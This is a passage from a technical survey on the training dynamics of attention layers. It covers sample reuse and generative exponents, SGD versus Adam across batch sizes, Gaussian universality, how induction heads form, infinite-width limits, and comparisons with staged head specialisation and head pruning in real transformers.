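Stagewise learning arises similarly in both families. Small initial weights start near a saddle and leave it first along the strongest direction. This is the direction with the largest input variance in the model of Zhang and colleagues, and the one along which the signal varies most across sequences in the single-location model of Sagitova and colleagues. The agreement makes staged learning one of these models' better-supported predictions, but staged learning still depends on the scale of the initial weights and the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses the linear-attention model under an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that equalises the size of each update across directions, and finds that all heads learn at the same time.

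Redundant heads have opposite effects in the two families. In the regression models, each head has a trainable output weight. Surplus heads either never grow, as in the approximation of Zhang and colleagues, or end up with no task because other heads take them all. The single-location model averages all heads equally, so idle heads cannot be switched off and add noise.

Trainable output weights do not fully explain the difference, because adding them to the single-location model helped little. In that model, a head may be essential for one sequence and misleading for the next, and a fixed output weight cannot suppress it for one without suppressing it for the other. In the regression models, a head that has learned a direction or a task is useful for every sequence. Redundancy should therefore do the most harm when heads specialise in different inputs and nothing later in the network can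 suppress the heads that do not apply to the current input.

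## Changing the training algorithm: repeated data, Adam and larger steps

The exact results for one-pass SGD assume fresh samples and, in most cases, small steps. Some also assume the squared loss or weights of fixed length. Language models train mostly on fresh text, but with Adam, momentum, gradient clipping and much larger steps. These changes can affect the power of d in the number of samples needed, the order in which the model learns directions, and where training ends.

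### Using a sample twice

Taking two gradient steps on each sample can remove the barrier set by the information exponent. *Repetita Iuvant* shows how this works for a student σ(w · x) and the correlation loss 1 − yσ(w · x). A first step of size η changes the weights to

w̃ = w + η y σ′(w · x) x.

If the second step uses the same x, the student's projection is now

w̃ · x = w · x + η ‖x‖² y σ′(w · x).

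Since ‖x‖² is close to d, an η of order 1/d is enough to shift the projection noticeably, by an amount that depends on the label. Writing z for w · x, the second step moves the weights along x in proportion to

y σ′(w̃ · x) ≈ y σ′(z) + ηd y² σ′(z)σ″(z) + ½(ηd)² y³ σ′(z)²σ‴(z) + …

One-pass SGD has only the first term, which is linear in the label. The other terms contain the label's square, cube and higher powers, as if someone had transformed the labels before training. Using a fresh sample in the second step would not produce these terms, because the weights would not yet depend on that sample's label.

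The target y = u³ − 3u, where u is the projection on the hidden direction, has information exponent 3. Its square is He_6 + 9He_4 + 18He_2 + 6, which has exponent 2, and its cube has exponent 1 because the average of y³u is 324. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. Equivalently, it is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which knowing the label changes the average of h_k(u). In one of the paper's examples, y is u multiplied by independent Gaussian noise. The average label is zero for every u, so the information exponent is infinite. But a large |y| makes a large |u| more likely, so the generative exponent is 2.

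*Repetita Iuvant* proves that, with η of order 1/d, weak recovery is possible with order d samples when polynomial transformations can lower the exponent to 1, and with order d log² d samples when they can lower it only to 2. Every polynomial target is in one of these two classes. In simulations, repeating samples sped up learning of He_3 and He_4 as predicted. One-pass SGD needs order d² and d³ samples for these targets, respectively. The proof requires the weights to stay on a sphere and, for a single neuron, covers only half of the random initializations.

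Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, found a similar effect with large batches. At d = 5,000, after two gradient steps on the same 15,000 samples, the student had a clear overlap with the hidden direction of He_3, while training on fresh batches learned nothing. For He_4, they proved that the number of steps needed grows with d, because the target is even and the student first has to break the symmetry between u and −u.

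Some targets stay hard to learn. Damian and colleagues construct smooth link functions with any generative exponent k and show that broad classes of efficient algorithms need at least order d^(k/2) samples to learn them, though for one class this relies on a standard conjecture. According to *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024), SGD with reused batches needs order d^(k−1) samples when k is at least 2, ignoring logarithms.

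Repeated data can also change the order of learning, removing some stages and creating others. For the target u_1 + He_3(u_2), one-pass SGD finds the first direction from order d samples and the second from order d², while with repetition both take order d. For He_4(u_1) + sign(u_1u_2u_3), *Repetita Iuvant* reports simulations in which the student found the first direction from repeated samples, which then helped it find the other two. One-pass SGD has no such shortcut for this target.

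### The first step has to be large enough

*From Information to Generative Exponent* calculates how the benefit depends on η. Under its conditions on the activation, and ignoring constants and logarithms, learning the cubic target at d = 1,000 takes about 1,000 samples when ηd = 1 and 100,000 when ηd = 0.1. When ηd is 0.03 or less, it takes a million, the same as one-pass SGD.

Ordinary one-pass SGD has no such transition, because its update is linear in the label at any learning rate. The lower bound of Barzilai and Shamir is consistent with this for steps up to about 1/√d. They expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps but not the number of samples. They also show that a low information exponent does not guarantee fast learning. The target sin(a · x), with a hidden vector a of length √d, has exponent 1, but one-pass SGD on a two-layer network cannot learn it in a number of steps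 polynomial in d.

However, a small change to one-pass training can get around the barrier. In the alternating method of *From Information to Generative Exponent*, each sample first updates the output weight, which is then used to update the hidden weights. The second update contains y², so for the cubic target the number of samples needed falls from order d² to nearly order d if the first step is large enough. Simulations at d = 50 showed the transition. Barzilai and Shamir's bound does not apply because it assumes that all weights used to compute a gradient were fixed before the sample arrived.

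The effect of passing over a fixed dataset many times in tiny steps is less clear. Dandi and colleagues expect the benefit to persist, but *From Information to Generative Exponent* notes that the best guarantees known for this case still depend on the information exponent. A rough calculation supports Dandi and colleagues' expectation. When a student trains on the average loss over n samples for time t, each sample's own gradient shifts its projection by about td/n. If n is proportional to d, this shift is not small, however small the individual steps are.

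### Would repetition help attention?

These proofs cover single input vectors. Arnaboldi and colleagues' sample counts for sequences assume fresh data, and there appears to be no corresponding theorem for attention trained by SGD on repeated sequences. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) applies the generative exponent to a sequence model, but it studies learning from examples in a prompt.

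Still, the same algebra applies to attention. Let f be the layer's output and f_i its derivative with respect to token i's projection on w. One step on the correlation loss adds η y Σ f_i x_i to w. Different tokens are nearly orthogonal, so this shifts token i's projection by about ηd y f_i. The update from a second step on the same sequence then contains a y² term, as before.

The target He_4(z*_1) + He_4(z*_2) has sequence information exponent 4, and positional encodings did not help SGD learn it. Its square has exponent 2. If the layer's own coefficient at that order is non-zero and has the right sign, repeating data should reduce the sample count from order d³ to order d log² d. Tied high-rank attention has less room to improve, because the sample count Xu and colleagues found for it is already close to the number of unknown weights.

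### Other nonlinear updates

Any algorithm whose update is nonlinear in the label can have the same advantage. With the absolute error |y − f| as the loss, the gradient depends on the sign of y − f, which usually matches the sign of y when the student's output f is small. For the cubic target, the sign of y has correlation −0.44 with u, so even fresh samples give a first-order signal. Gradient clipping has a similar effect at batch size 1, because it limits the influence of large labels. The effect is weaker in larger batches, where clipping acts on the average gradient.

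Momentum adds up past gradients but does not recompute them on the same samples with new weights, so the update stays linear in each label. In the limit of small steps, momentum β multiplies the effective step size by 1/(1 − β), a factor of 50 for β = 0.98, and otherwise leaves the equations unchanged.

The gap between the two exponents also matters less for language models than for regression. Language models train with cross-entropy loss, whose gradient for each possible next token is the token's predicted probability minus an indicator, which is 1 if that token came next and 0 otherwise. Any function of a discrete label is a weighted sum of such indicators. The lowest information exponent among the indicators therefore equals the generative exponent, and one-pass training can use it without repeating data.

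### SGD and Adam on language models

For years, the standard view was that SGD trains transformers much worse than Adam does. Two studies from 2025 found that this depends heavily on batch size. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, compared Adam with SGD plus momentum, tuning the learning rate and momentum of both. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, tested SGD without momentum against Adam, Muon and Adafactor, a variant of Adam that uses less memory. (Their Muon runs used Adam for the embedding and output layers.)

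| Comparison | Parameters | Training tokens | Sequences per batch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marek and colleagues | 30 million | 0.6 billion | 1 to 4,096 | All four similar at the smallest batches; gaps widen with batch size |
| Srećković and colleagues | 160 million | 1.3 billion | 64, 256, 1,024 | SGD matches Adam at 64 and falls far behind at 1,024 |
| Srećković and colleagues | 410 million | 8.2 billion | 8 | SGD slightly ahead |
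| Srećković and colleagues | 1 billion | 13.9 billion | 16 | SGD slightly ahead |

SGD's lead in the last two rows is weak evidence that it is the better optimiser. Srećković and colleagues kept Adam's β_2, which sets how slowly its running average of squared gradients decays, at 0.95 for all batch sizes. At that value, a gradient's contribution halves in about 14 steps. Marek and colleagues found that Adam needs a much slower decay at small batch sizes. At batch size 1, they used β_2 = 0.9999, for which halving takes about 6,900 steps. With better tuning, Adam might have matched or beaten SGD in these runs too.

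For a fixed number of tokens, larger batches also mean fewer steps. In the experiment of Marek and colleagues, batch size 1 allows about 1.2 million steps and batch size 4,096 only 286. Srećković and colleagues separated the effect of batch size from that of step count by also comparing runs with equal numbers of steps. At large batch sizes, SGD kept improving with longer training and could eventually catch up with Adam.

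In the solvable models, SGD with batch size B and step size γ needs tB/γ samples to reach time t. A larger batch therefore needs no extra samples if γ grows in proportion to it. Once curvature prevents γ from growing, each further doubling of the batch doubles the number of samples. This would explain the observed loss of efficiency, but the small-step theory does not predict the batch size at which the loss begins in a transformer.

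### Why Adam copes better with large batches

Kunstner and colleagues proposed that SGD does worse than Adam because it learns rare tokens slowly. Srećković and colleagues tested this by sorting tokens into ten groups by frequency. At batch size 1,024, SGD was worse than Adam in every group, and the gap was largest for rare tokens. At batch size 64, this pattern disappeared, although the token frequencies were just as uneven. Rare tokens may therefore contribute to the gap, but they cannot explain it alone.

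The direction of the update seems to matter more than its length. At batch size 1,024, updates with Adam's direction and SGD's length performed about as well as Adam, and the reverse combination performed about as well as SGD. Clipping the largest 10% of the entries in SGD's momentum narrowed the gap between SGD and Adam but didn't close it. These entries occurred throughout the network, but most often in the normalisation layers, which the solvable attention models leave out.

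Srećković and colleagues explain the role of batch size with sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. If a weight's gradient has mean g and Gaussian noise of size s per sample, the average move is proportional to

erf(√(B/2) g/s).

For g/s = 0.01, this is 0.064 at B = 64 and 0.25 at B = 1,024. A batch 16 times larger makes each step almost four times as effective, until the function saturates. For SGD, the average move at a given step size is proportional to g, whatever the batch size. The same pattern appeared in simple quadratic problems, even when all blocks of parameters had similar curvature, so it does not depend on the transformer architecture. The formula is exact only for sign descent with Gaussian noise, not for Adam.

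### What Adam changes in the solvable models

In models with one hidden vector, Adam may make little difference. If that vector has no dominant entries, all entries of the gradient have almost the same average square at the start. With a long memory, Adam then divides them all by nearly the same number and behaves like SGD with momentum and a different step size, so the information exponent should still determine how many samples are needed. With a very short memory and one sample per batch, Adam comes close to sign descent, whose update depends on the sign of the label and can therefore avoid the limit set by that exponent. Both conclusions are inferred from the form of the updates and are not proved for Adam.

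The order and timing of learning are more sensitive to the optimiser. When the value, query and key weights are separate, they take 99 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 1 under gradient flow, but only 0.99 with updates of constant size 1. Noise reduces Adam's advantage, but an optimiser that enlarges small gradients can still shorten a plateau caused by small initial weights. It can also bring successive stages of learning closer together, consistent with the result that all heads learn at the same time under an idealised Muon.

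Predictions of where training ends have been more reliable so far, since Adam reached the predicted minima in the high-rank simulations. Those predictions assume that the loss includes a penalty on squared weights. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, instead shrinks the weights separately, after Adam has rescaled the gradient. Its end point therefore need not minimise the penalised loss, and the learned weights may not have the predicted spectrum. The SGD comparisons do not test this, because Srećković and colleagues used no weight decay.

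## Changing the data and the architecture

The solvable models simplify the data and the network as well as the training algorithm. Most use Gaussian tokens, a fixed sequence length L and a target that the learner can represent. The input to a language model is a sequence of words from a finite vocabulary, often longer than d, and the model's attention layers alternate with feed-forward networks. No exact theory drops all of these simplifications, but several drop one or two.

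### When Gaussian tokens are enough

Under Gaussian universality, non-Gaussian inputs give the same learning curves as Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. The idea comes from the central limit theorem. Suppose the d entries of a token x are independent and equal to 1 or −1. For a unit vector w, the projection z = w · x has mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment

E[z⁴] = 3 − 2 Σ w_i⁴.

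A standard Gaussian has a fourth moment of 3. If w spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 entries, the fourth moment of z is 2.998, and a function of z behaves almost as it would for Gaussian tokens. If w has a single non-zero entry, the fourth moment is 1 and z² always equals 1, so a target such as z² contains no information about the hidden direction.

Training complicates the argument because the learned weights depend on the data. Hu and Lu (2023) established universality of the training and test errors for random-feature models, in which only the last layer is trained. Boncoraglio and colleagues state that their results for high-rank attention hold far beyond Gaussian data, but they cite other work for this rather than proving it for their layer. No general proof appears to exist for trained attention. Sagitova and colleagues ran a test with handwritten digits but kept Gaussian noise in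 every token.

The argument applies poorly to words. Suppose the vocabulary has d words, each with its own coordinate, and a token is √d times that coordinate vector with a random sign. The token has the same mean and covariance as a standard Gaussian vector. Let the target be (v · x)² for a spread-out v, and let w equal v except for a random sign on each entry. Then (w · x)² equals the target for every word, so the risk is zero even though the overlap m is close to zero. For Gaussian tokens, the risk at m = 0 is 4, the highest possible value. The overlap doesn't determine the risk for words because the learner can fit each word separately. Real models turn words into dense embeddings, which brings the projections closer to Gaussian, but the number of different inputs stays finite.

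Unequal word frequencies make a single overlap even less informative. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the most common word makes up about 9% of the text and the 10,000th most common appears about once in 114,000 words. In the example above, SGD updates a word's weight only when that word appears, so the rarer word takes about 10,000 times as long to learn.

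### Correlated tokens and long contexts

Correlations between positions are easier to include if the tokens remain Gaussian. In the high-rank theory of Xu and colleagues, the mean score between two positions is their correlation times m = Tr(S)/√d. When m = 4, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring tokens adds 2 to their mean score, which multiplies the exponential in the softmax by 7.4. In untied attention, m settles long before the overlap with the teacher grows, so a layer could learn to attend to correlated neighbours before it learns which features matter.

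Text also has correlations at many distances, which theorists can model with a hierarchical grammar. The grammar starts from one symbol and repeatedly replaces each symbol with several others, so the final tokens are the leaves of a tree. Suppose every symbol is 1 or −1, has two children and has correlation 0.5 with each of them. Two leaves whose nearest common ancestor is h levels up then have correlation 4^(−h). Detecting a correlation c takes about 1/c² samples, which is 16 for h = 1 and 4,096 for h = 3, so correlations over longer distances become detectable as the dataset grows. Such calculations give the sample size needed to detect each level, but not how SGD changes the weights during training.

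Fixing L is also a restriction, and the in-context regression models avoid it by letting L grow with d. *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) does the same for softmax attention with several heads. In its limit, L and the head width grow in proportion, L is at most d, and the tokens are orthogonal. With random weights, every token attends almost uniformly to the whole context. The small deviations have the same effect on the singular values of the output as a linear function of the scores plus independent Gaussian noise. If β is the standard deviation of the scores, the linear part supplies a fraction β²/(e^(β²) − 1) of the variance, which is 58% for β = 1 and 7% for β = 2.

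This theorem replaces the softmax, rather than the data, with a Gaussian model, and it requires random queries. It can therefore describe training a linear readout on frozen attention, but not training the attention itself. A trained head that selects one token must fall outside the theorem's regime, because that token's score must grow roughly as log L.

With strong attention, the output also approaches its infinite-context limit more slowly as the context grows. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (2025) compares attention over L Gaussian tokens with attention over infinitely many. Its bound on the error of the average output falls as L^(−1/(2(1 + H²))), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where H is the operator norm of the query-key matrix, adjusted for the token covariance. Halving the bound takes 4 times as many tokens for H near 0, 16 times as many for H = 1 and 1,024 times as many for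 H = 2. The logarithmic factor is (log L)^((d+1)/2), so the bound is of little use when d is large.

### A task that one layer cannot do cheaply

In most solvable models, the target has the same form as the learner. Boncoraglio and colleagues use independent Gaussian noise to represent whatever their scores cannot express. But in language, much of what a single layer misses is structure that another layer could use. The standard example is the induction head, which predicts B after an A if the sequence A B appeared earlier.

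The mechanism normally uses two layers because the token B initially contains no information about what came before it. In the first layer, each token attends to the previous one and copies its identity. In the second, the final A attends to the token that carries a copied A, which is B, and copies B to the output.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer needs a size proportional to L, where size is the product of the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the bits of precision. They consider a sequence with, say, 1,000 unknown bits, each preceded by a slot. One slot contains the query symbol, and the correct output is the bit after it. In one layer, the bits affect the output only through sums that are the same whichever slot contains the symbol. Since any bit could be the answer, these sums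 must preserve all 1,000. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and order log L bits of precision.

A one-layer transformer with 12 heads, an embedding dimension of 768 and 16 bits of precision already has a size of about 147,000. Ignoring constants, the theorem therefore doesn't rule out a one-layer solution for contexts of many thousands of tokens. Training may not find such a solution, however. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on this task.

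### How training builds an induction head

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* that gradient descent can build both layers. Each training sequence comes from its own random Markov chain, in which every symbol depends on the one before. The model has to predict what follows the last symbol, so it must estimate the chain's transition probabilities from the sequence. Early in training, the gradient for the first layer is largest at the earlier position whose symbol shares the most information with the current one. In a Markov chain that is the previous position, because each further step back can only reduce the shared information.

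An example with two symbols shows why Gaussian tokens would miss this. Suppose half of the chains repeat the previous symbol with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. Averaged over all sequences, neighbouring symbols have correlation 0, and symbols two places apart have correlation 0.64. Gaussian tokens with the same covariances would have no link between neighbours. But up to a common factor, the formula of Nichani and colleagues gives a gradient of 0.64 for the previous position, 0 for two back and 0.41 for three back. The gradient depends on how the symbols are related within each sequence, which the average covariance doesn't capture.

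The proof simplifies training considerably by fixing most weights in the pattern that trained models develop and training the first layer before the second. The second layer starts as a small multiple of the identity, so it already matches equal symbols weakly. Without this weak matching, the first layer would have no gradient. The proof also requires the sequence to be long compared with the vocabulary. In experiments with 10 symbols and sequences of length 20, two-layer models developed the same pattern when all their weights were trained.

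Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, study both layers learning together. Their sequences contain N pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of those items, and the model must return its label. The model has no value matrices and stores each layer's output separately from its input. If the weights start at zero and follow the population gradient, and the data have no preferred directions, then 19 numbers determine all 28d² weights throughout training. This reduction follows from symmetry, so it is exact at any d.

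In simulations, only three of these numbers grew large. They control the output layer, the matching in the second layer and the copying in the first. Muşat and colleagues prove that they emerge in this order when the inputs are orthonormal, only these three numbers are trained, and the query always comes from the last pair. The output layer takes time of order N, and the other two take order N².

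The output layer can start learning before the attention layers do, because uniform attention already returns an average that includes the correct label. Learning to use this average lowers the loss by only 1/(2N + 3) of its initial value, or about 1% for N = 50. Uniform attention in the first layer also copies a little of each item into its label, so the second layer can start learning to match items. Once the second layer works, the first receives a strong gradient. The loss therefore stays almost flat while the output layer and second layer develop. This order differs from the staged training of Nichani and colleagues but agrees with the stacked low-rank model, in which the last layer also became learnable first.

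In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study how much data the copying layer needs. They use discrete tokens and long sequences, though d still goes to infinity before L. They calculate which attention matrix is most probable given the data and random initial weights. Two order parameters describe this matrix: the strength of uniform attention and the strength of attention to the previous token.

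In the example studied by Lavie and colleagues, the most probable matrix for softmax attention jumps from nearly uniform attention to copying at about n = 300. The two patterns are separate minima, as in the transition from positional to content-based attention found by Cui and colleagues. Linear attention first learns to average the context and then moves smoothly towards copying. Training with Adam produced the same contrast. However, the theory assumes large label noise and small weights. It predicts which pattern is favoured at each dataset size, but not when training reaches it. Lavie and colleagues also point out that one cannot tell from growth rates such as N² whether a change is a true phase transition or is rapid but smooth.

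In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extend the symmetry argument to attention with several layers and heads, ordinary residual paths, and tasks that require longer matches or several lookups. They prove that weights starting in a certain low-dimensional set remain there under gradient descent. In their experiments, weights that started elsewhere also moved towards this set, but they have not proved this. When several circuits could solve the task, the initial weights determined which one the model learned, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes.

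The number of coordinates grows quickly with depth. With eight heads per layer and blocks of two tokens, the construction allows up to 324 coordinates for each second-layer head and 26,244 for each third-layer head. Many analyses avoid this growth by fixing part of the network. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, from November 2026, studies a two-layer model whose second-layer heads learn to move forwards and backtrack through a graph, but it assumes the copying first layer instead of training it.

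### Feed-forward blocks, residual paths and normalisation

Residual paths are the easiest of these parts to add, and both low-rank and high-rank theories already include them in stacked attention. Feed-forward networks are harder to add. A network with a fixed number of hidden units adds only that many projections to a low-rank model, so the risk still depends on finitely many order parameters. This argument doesn't apply to real transformers, where the number of hidden units is usually several times d.

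Normalisation, which rescales each token to a fixed length, has little effect on the input of a single solvable layer, because the length of a Gaussian token with d = 1,000 varies by only about 2%. It matters more in deeper networks. Averaging L independent tokens divides the length by √L, and normalisation restores it, which changes the size of the next layer's scores.

Feed-forward networks and layer normalisation can also change which tasks a network can do. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves that, under a condition on the attention patterns, two attention layers with one head each cannot represent an induction head that matches four or more previous symbols. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can match any number of symbols if the model also has a feed-forward network and layer normalisation. The paper's gradient descent result is narrower,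 since it covers matches of one symbol and the training of only the positional encodings and attention, with the remaining parts assumed to be nearly optimal.

### Transformers of infinite size

Another approach keeps nearly the whole transformer and makes it infinitely large. In *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) use a heuristic method from statistical physics to derive training equations for networks with feed-forward blocks, residual paths, layer normalisation and separate query, key and value matrices.

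If the width N of each head goes to infinity, a stable limit of SGD requires dividing query-key products by N instead of the usual √N. All heads in a layer then learn the same function. In vision transformers trained for 2,500 steps, the variance between heads fell as 1/N² with this scaling but did not fall with the usual one. Heads do specialise in the model of Sagitova and colleagues, but they start with differences of order 1/√d and need a time of order log d to separate. Bordelon and colleagues take the infinite-width limit with the number of steps fixed, which leaves no time for such small differences to grow.

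Heads remain different from one another if their number goes to infinity while their width stays fixed. Depth needs its own scaling. In infinitely deep networks, the attention weights still learn if each layer's contribution is divided by the depth, but they freeze if it is divided by the square root of the depth. Bordelon and colleagues also trained small language models on web text with Adam for 10,000 steps. More heads lowered the loss under both attention scalings, wider heads helped much more with the usual scaling, and extra depth helped little.

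The equations hold the dataset, the number of steps and L fixed, so they can describe how width affects training on given data, but not how many samples SGD needs to find a hidden direction as d grows. Solving them also takes a lot of computation, because they track a similarity between every two combinations of input, position and training step. With 100 sequences of 10 tokens and 100 steps, one table of these similarities has 10^10 entries.

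*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) and *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (Liu and Herty, 2026) give rigorous limits with infinitely many heads and layers. Both describe the heads by a probability distribution over their weights and prove that the equations for training this distribution have a unique solution. The table compares these limits with the symmetry approach.

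| Theory | What becomes infinite | What it retains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordelon and colleagues | Head width, number of heads or depth | Almost the full architecture | Growing datasets, training times and contexts; a proof |
| Barboni and colleagues | Depth and heads, with any number of tokens | Residual paths, trained queries and values | Feed-forward blocks and trained keys; convergence only from a small initial loss |
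| Liu and Herty | Tokens, heads and depth | Interaction between tokens and weights as both evolve | Global convergence beyond one layer, and without an entropy penalty |
| Musat and colleagues | Nothing | Several layers and heads, discrete tokens | Data without exact symmetries; a proof for general initial weights |

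## Comparison with measurements on real transformers

A solvable model and a trained transformer can produce similar curves for different reasons. A convincing explanation should therefore pass four tests:

- Prediction: the model predicts something that its designers did not build in.
- Robustness: the prediction survives reasonable changes to the model.
- Mechanism: the same mechanism exists inside the trained network.
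- Intervention: changing the supposed cause in a real network changes the outcome as predicted.

Five observations about trained transformers are similar enough to results from solvable models to compare with them. So far, the agreement is only qualitative in all five cases.

### Heads and abilities that emerge in stages

BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words, is a clear example of sudden specialisation. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained its 12-layer version from three random seeds. At each checkpoint, they measured how often a head attended most to the word that the current word modifies, called its grammatical parent. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The grammatical-parent score jumped as this drop began, and accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, started to climb shortly afterwards.

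*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a two-layer, attention-only model with 3 million parameters learned in stages. It learned which token tends to follow which by step 900 and common longer phrases by step 6,500, then formed an induction circuit between steps 6,500 and 17,000. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimates the complexity of each head in the same kind of model, roughly how precisely the head's weights must be set to keep the loss low. The heads had similar complexity curves early in training, which later diverged according to the heads' final roles.

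This resembles the model of Sagitova and colleagues, in which heads first move together and then split. Staging passes the prediction test because the loss function has no term that explicitly creates plateaus, and it passes the robustness test because it appears in both the single-location and the regression models. The order of the stages is less impressive, since the theorist chooses which direction is strongest. Predicting the order for text would require measuring the strength of each pattern before training.

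The closest comparison comes from Catteau and colleagues, who trained BERT-Small (four layers of eight heads, d = 512) on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. Each run took 10,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, which is about 43 passes through the largest set and 2,560 through the smallest. They evaluated the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Averaged over five seeds, the grammatical-parent score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, as the head overlaps do in their solvable model.

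Several details weaken the match:

- For signals of different strengths, the theory predicts a cascade, but the four most common grammatical relations emerged at the same dataset size. The theory allows this only if they are about equally strong.
- The critical dataset size depends on the learning rate, because early stopping takes the place of a weight penalty. It is therefore not a property of the data alone.
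- The overall score uses the single best head for all relations, so a rise in it does not show that the heads have divided the work.

Visible differences between heads would not be enough to show that they have specialised. With weak regularisation, the theory of Catteau and colleagues has a phase in which two heads differ only because they fit noise in the training set differently, and neither has learned the direction that requires specialisation.

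Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also intervened during training. They added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words, with these results after 100,000 steps:

| Attention to grammatical relations | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
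| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

The penalty lowered grammatical accuracy, so this form of specialisation seems to matter for grammatical ability. But the timing only partly fits the solvable models. When the penalty lasted well beyond step 6,000, by which time the network had adopted another strategy, the jump never happened. This resembles the competition between position and content, where a run settles in one of two minima. But a brief penalty made the jump earlier and larger, whereas in a simple escape from a saddle, holding the overlaps near zero would delay their exponential growth and therefore the jump. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that the network learned other patterns during the penalty, which then helped it to learn the grammatical ones.

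Larger models show sudden changes too. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), one head in a 160-million-parameter model put 0.9% of its attention on a repeated word at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. The share then fell to 69% before rising to 93%. This head was chosen for its role in the final model and then traced back through training, so the result does not show how typical such a jump is. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports that the number of active heads in a language model grew from 113 to 423 during training, and that broad roles appeared before specialised ones.

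Heads in real transformers also lose their roles, which the solvable models do not explain. Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three language models with about 1 billion active parameters each. Of the heads that were induction heads either when the circuit formed or at the end, only about a third were induction heads at both times. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes a similar handover, in which some heads lose influence and others come to encode the same information. In the single-location model, misplaced heads can switch direction after the first split, but the heads then settle into a stable arrangement.

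Hoogland and colleagues offer a rival explanation for the stages, based on singular learning theory. In this theory, a Bayesian learner with n samples favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ log n,

where λ measures the solution's complexity. If a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a λ 10 higher than a simple one, it wins only when n exceeds about 9,100. The switch is sudden, although the formula contains neither attention nor hidden directions. Its application to SGD is an analogy, however.

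Stages in which a network becomes simpler could help separate the explanations. Hoogland and colleagues point out that existing theories of stagewise learning mostly describe growing complexity. The estimated λ of the two-layer language model fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. They saw a larger fall in a transformer trained on in-context regression, the same task that the solvable regression models are trained on. After the transformer had learned the task, many of its normalisation weights shrank to zero and its predictions for unusually large inputs got worse. The solvable models cannot reproduce this stage because they have no normalisation layers.

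### Heads that can be removed

In 2019, Michel et al. and Voita et al. separately found that trained transformers work well without many of their attention heads. According to *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026), a single head per layer was often enough. Many important heads had recognisable roles, such as tracking positions, grammatical relations or rare words.

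In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. They removed the heads that attend most to the beginning-of-text marker, without retraining. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and perplexity on ordinary text. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

| Model | Pruning ratio | Accuracy | Perplexity |
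|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 → 0.641 | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 → 0.643 | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 → 0.694 | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 → 0.631 | 7.7 → 20.6 |

Whether a head is redundant depends on what is measured. Llama's accuracy fell by four percentage points, but its perplexity rose by a factor of 2.7. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury (2026) removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL and improved its perplexity by 0.92 on the benchmark used to choose them. The pruned model also reproduced 91.5% fewer memorised passages, so many of the removed heads had contributed to reproducing them. Some heads are also irreplaceable. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025), removing one head in the first layer brought performance close to zero.

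Solvable models produce spare heads easily, but mostly because the theorist gives the student more heads than the target needs. Surplus heads add noise in the single-location model but do no harm in the regression models, so predictions about how much a spare head hurts fail the robustness test. None of these models predicts what share of a language model's heads can be removed.

Sok and colleagues explain differently why some heads can be removed. Softmax attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to contribute still has to attend somewhere, and it can attend to the marker at the beginning of the sequence, which carries no content. Many removable heads would then be inactive on most inputs rather than duplicates of other heads. Depth may also matter, because each update in later layers is small compared with the signal on the residual path, so removing a head there has less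 effect.

### The spectrum of query-key matrices

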